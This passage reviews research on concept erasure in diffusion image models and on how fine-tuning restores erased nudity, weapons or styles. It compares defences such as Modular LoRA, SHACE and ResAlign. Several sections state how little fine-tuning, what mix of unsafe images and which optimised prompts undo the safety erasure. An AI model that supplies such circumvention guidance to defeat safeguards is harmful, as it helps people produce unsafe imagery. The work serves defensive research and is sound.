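Very little fine-tuning was enough to bring unsafe images back. The team varied the Pokémon set from 5 to 848 pictures, and even the smallest sets weakened the erasure within the first steps, after which the rate of unsafe images levelled off. Larger sets weakened it further over time, and about 70% of the images from some SDD models were unsafe. Samples taken every 200 steps showed that nudity came back before the anime style appeared. A user who stopped early because the style wasn't right yet could therefore already have an unsafe model.

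Later fine-tuning doesn't always bring unsafe images back. When the team applied ESD to the whole model and then trained a Pokémon adapter, the share of images classified as unsafe barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found the same problem in a wider range of methods. After they erased 100 celebrities with ESD and fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, recognition of the erased people rose from 14% to 95%. The share of images flagged as unsafe rose from 55% to 84% with ESD and from 32% to 88% with EraseDiff. With MACE, it rose only from 28% to 32%.

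UCE was the most stable. It successfully kept recognition of the erased celebrities below 1%, but its rate on unsafe content was already 65% and rose to 67%, so there was little erasure left to lose. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased object could appear when the prompt didn't ask for it. For example, a model that was supposed to forget cars but keep aeroplanes sometimes produced a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

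### Taking the safety module off during training

Kim and colleagues traced part of the problem to the adapter that the user trains. They trained one on five pictures of sports shoes while the safety adapter was attached, then moved it to the original model, which had no safety adapter. There, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% for an adapter trained directly on the original model. The shoe adapter had apparently learned to reverse the safety change as well as to draw the shoes. When they trained a Pokémon adapter the same way and subtracted it from the original model, nudity fell somewhat.

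Their remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the safety change in an adapter of its own. The user detaches it, trains on the unprotected model, and attaches it again before generating images:

$$W^\star = W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W^\star_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety adapter, and $\Delta W^\star_{\text{ft}}$ is the adapter trained without it. Because the safety adapter is absent during training, the new adapter has nothing to undo. Compared with ordinary adapter training, average nudity after fine-tuning on the three cartoon sets fell from 17.1% to 6.1% for ESD and from 29.1% to 1.8% for SDD. The fine-tuned models also learned new subjects about as well as before. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution, and it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning has the unprotected model.

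### Why erased concepts return

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and some of those changes also affect the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified, linear diffusion model, some of the erased concept returns if the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights overlap at all with the directions that represent the concept. Even a small overlap can have a large effect, because the weights move easily in directions where the training pictures vary little. Real image models aren't linear, so the proof shows how re-emergence can happen but can't be used to predict how much will occur.

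*Erased but Recoverable* examines which parts of the network make an erasure easy to undo. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own part of the weight matrices that produce queries, keys and values. When the researchers fine-tuned an unaltered model, some heads hardly changed. After they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. The paper's explanation is that later training pulls stable heads back towards their original behaviour, so an erasure stored in them is easily lost.

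The measurement fits that account but doesn't establish it. It compares the heads with those in the original model only after fine-tuning, so a head that the erasure had barely changed would also look close to the original.

### How SHACE chooses what to leave alone

The paper's method, SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), first finds the stable heads, then keeps the erasure out of them. To find them, the researchers fine-tune the original model on five harmless subjects, such as a dog and a backpack, using three common techniques. DreamBooth teaches a model one subject from a few pictures, LoRA trains an adapter, and Custom Diffusion changes a limited part of the weights. They save a copy of the model every 200 steps, up to step 1,000, and give every copy the same prompts and starting noise.

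For each head, they find the eight main directions in which its outputs vary and compare them with the original eight:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\lVert U_0^{T}U_s\rVert_F^2}{8}$$

The columns of $U_0$ and $U_s$ hold the directions before fine-tuning and at step $s$, and the double bars with an $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If six of the eight directions stayed the same and the other two became perpendicular to all the old ones, the similarity would be 6/8, or 0.75. A head can keep its directions while its output becomes much stronger or weaker, so SHACE also measures the change in strength. The final score is higher for heads that stay similar both on average and in the worst case, and lower for heads that fluctuate.

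SHACE selects the 30 highest-scoring heads in the cross-attention layers and freezes their weights. It then trains the remaining weights towards a target of the same form as ESD's, using several prompts and generated pictures of the concept.

An experiment on erasing the concept of guns tests whether the choice of heads matters. The table shows how often a gun appeared before and after DreamBooth training on a dog. An attack program optimised the prompts in the last two columns to get past the erasure.

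| Heads left untouched | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

Freezing heads clearly helped, but on ordinary prompts any 30 heads worked about as well as the stable ones. SHACE did much better on optimised prompts, mostly because it started from a lower rate. The increases were similar, at 6 percentage points for the stable heads and 8 to 10 for the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence for restricting where an erasure is applied, but weaker evidence that the restriction works because the heads are stable.

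Adding the frozen heads to ordinary ESD also reduced re-emergence. After the same fine-tuning on dogs, guns appeared in 10% of the combined model's images, compared with 24% for ESD alone.

### ResAlign: rehearsing later fine-tuning

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, take a different approach. Their method, ResAlign, repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model during safety training, checks how much unsafe ability comes back, and adjusts the original to reduce it. In simplified notation, it makes this quantity as small as possible:

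$$H(\theta)+\alpha D(\theta)+\beta\big[H(\theta_{\text{FT}})-H(\theta)\big]$$

$H$ measures how well a model can draw unsafe pictures, and $D$ measures how far it has drifted from the original on harmless prompts. The weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ belong to the fine-tuned copy, so the bracketed term measures how much unsafe ability fine-tuning restores. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

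The difficulty is working out how a change to $\theta$ would alter $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, since tracing every step of the rehearsal would take too much memory. ResAlign assumes that a short round of fine-tuning ends near where it began. It treats the result as the solution of a simpler problem, which balances the fine-tuning loss against distance from the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\Big[L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2\Big]$$

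The program then needs only the end point, and the whole training takes about one GPU hour. Li and colleagues suggest that the training works by moving the model's weights to a region where small changes have little effect on unsafe content.

They tested the result by fine-tuning for 200 steps on each of two harmless collections, DreamBench++ and a selection from DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged on I2P's sexual prompts. The rate for unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 36.0%.

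| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn removed nudity better than most other methods in earlier comparisons, yet 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless images brought most of it back. A low rate of unsafe images at release is evidently a poor guide to the rate after fine-tuning.

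The standard version of ResAlign can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures for unsafe prompts and for prompts close to them in meaning, a drawback the table doesn't show. Replacing its measure of harm with ESD's target should give more sensible pictures, but with that change the share of images flagged was 6.1% before fine-tuning and up to 11.8% afterwards.

### SHACE and ResAlign compared

*Erased but Recoverable* objects that ResAlign depends on the kinds of fine-tuning its developers rehearse, so it may work less well against others. ResAlign's own tests partly support this, since broader rehearsal made it much more effective. Rehearsal with a fixed set of pictures and settings left 18.3% of images unsafe after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. Varying the pictures cut that to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well cut it to 1.9%.

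The SHACE team tested the objection with two fine-tuning techniques, BOFT and LoHa, that neither SHACE nor ResAlign had used in preparation. ResAlign's gun rate rose from 4% to 14% with BOFT and 12% with LoHa, while SHACE's rose from 0% to 4% with both. All the gun rates on ordinary prompts are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test, so the difference between the two methods would be only a few images. SHACE also relies on foreseen techniques, since it selects its heads by trying three of them.

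ResAlign also did well on some fine-tuning techniques it hadn't been trained against. Custom Diffusion was one of these, yet Li and colleagues found that only 0.1% of images were unsafe after fine-tuning with it. In the SHACE team's nudity test, shown in the table, every model learned to draw a particular dog from four pictures. ResAlign produced nudity there at the same rate before and after Custom Diffusion.

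| Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Co-Erasing, which learns from images and text | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The rates before fine-tuning are high partly because the test counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. SHACE had the lowest rate in every column after fine-tuning, and Co-Erasing matched it only before fine-tuning.

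The results were more mixed with optimised prompts. SHACE's nudity rate rose from 14% before fine-tuning to 26–32% afterwards, while ResAlign's went from 38% to 38–40%. SHACE still allowed less nudity after fine-tuning, so a developer who cares about the final rate would choose it on these results. ResAlign lost less of its initial protection, so it did better if persistence means only resistance to change.

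SHACE doesn't do best on every concept. After DreamBooth, Van Gogh's style appeared in 4% of its images, compared with 2% of UCE's. Longer training did little further harm to SHACE, with guns appearing in 8% of its images after 600 steps. SHACE's developers made these comparisons themselves, and their main test of later fine-tuning used pictures of a single dog. They got similar results with a person and a vase, but didn't try a large collection of pictures of people, which the cartoon experiments suggest would be a harder test.

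*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) describes a hardening step that takes about six minutes and is applied after a concept has been erased from a model. The step restricts weight changes using concepts that look like the erased one. When the erased concept was a golf ball, pearls and eggs worked better than other sports balls, which suggests that visual likeness matters more than category.

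After hardening, golf balls returned at the fourth of ten fine-tuning stages instead of the first. Van Gogh's style peaked at a recognition rate of 28.6%, below the 30% that the team counted as a return. The paper's statement that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure is therefore too strong.

### Deliberate retraining on unsafe images

All the fine-tuning described so far used harmless pictures. Someone who wants unsafe images can train on unsafe pictures instead, which pushes the model directly towards the erased concept. Li and colleagues cite evidence that as few as 20 fine-tuning steps can largely restore it.

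They also tested mixtures of safe and unsafe pictures. When at least a fifth of the fine-tuning pictures were unsafe, models protected by most older methods produced unsafe images at close to the unprotected model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs at every proportion, but it rose too. Its developers consider perfect resistance to harmful data difficult, if not impossible, because a model that learns new subjects easily can learn an erased one as if it were new. SHACE's developers also do not guarantee that their method prevents deliberate relearning.

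Other methods are meant to resist re-emergence. Pan, Gao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, proposed an early defence that builds on networks' tendency to forget old knowledge as they learn. In ResAlign's tests of fine-tuning on harmless pictures, both versions of this defence produced more unsafe images than ESD, and one raised FID from 17 to 47.

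Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, propose a way to make erased concepts harder to relearn. They argue that a model relearns nudity easily partly because it retains related harmless concepts, such as skin. Their method trains the model so that relearning the erased concept damages those related concepts. The paper describes its aim as slowing relearning in one place and as preventing it in another. Aladawi and colleagues object that the mechanism doesn't distinguish malicious training from legitimate training. Someone adapting a model for medical illustration might trigger the damage.

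Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, claim robust resistance to relearning while keeping the model useful. Their method alternates between scrambling the network's internal response to the unwanted concept and ordinary training on safe pictures. In a test with Van Gogh's style, an ESD model relearned the style within about 100 steps, whereas GIFT prevented this for about 600. After that, the GIFT model copied its training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. An older method, IMMA, kept producing noise instead of the style, but it also badly damaged pictures of safe subjects.

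There is therefore fairly good evidence that developers can reduce accidental loss of safety. The evidence is much thinner for deliberate retraining, where the best results show delay or partial recovery, and an attacker may be able to train for longer. If the original model is public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacker doesn't need to retrain.

### Fine-tuning services and released weights

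A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps control of the training. It can reject unsafe pictures, which makes deliberate retraining harder. But Kim and colleagues point out that these filters don't prevent re-emergence, because harmless pictures can cause it. The company can also use Modular LoRA without giving customers the unprotected model. Before it makes a fine-tuned model available, it can repeat the safety tests, and it can run an image filter on everything the model produces. The tests should include pictures of people even if the customer asked only for cartoons.

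A developer who releases weights can do none of this once users have downloaded them. Modular LoRA is a poor fit here, because users would need the unprotected model for training and could leave the safety adapter off. SHACE or ResAlign is a better fit, because the protection is part of the weights and holds up reasonably well when an honest user fine-tunes the model on a new subject. Before release, the developer can also fine-tune the model on several harmless datasets and publish the rate of unsafe images after each one.

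Users who share their own adapters need to test them as well. The shoe adapter contained no backdoor and was trained on five harmless pictures, yet it made the original model more likely to produce harmful images. Unlike a malicious adapter, it could do this without its maker knowing.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether a developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to the user who accidentally restores it. At present, developers can't guarantee permanent erasure, and ordinary users have little reason to suspect that fine-tuning on cartoons could undo it. A warning in the model's documentation, with a short set of test prompts to run after fine-tuning, would at least let users check whether the concept has returned.
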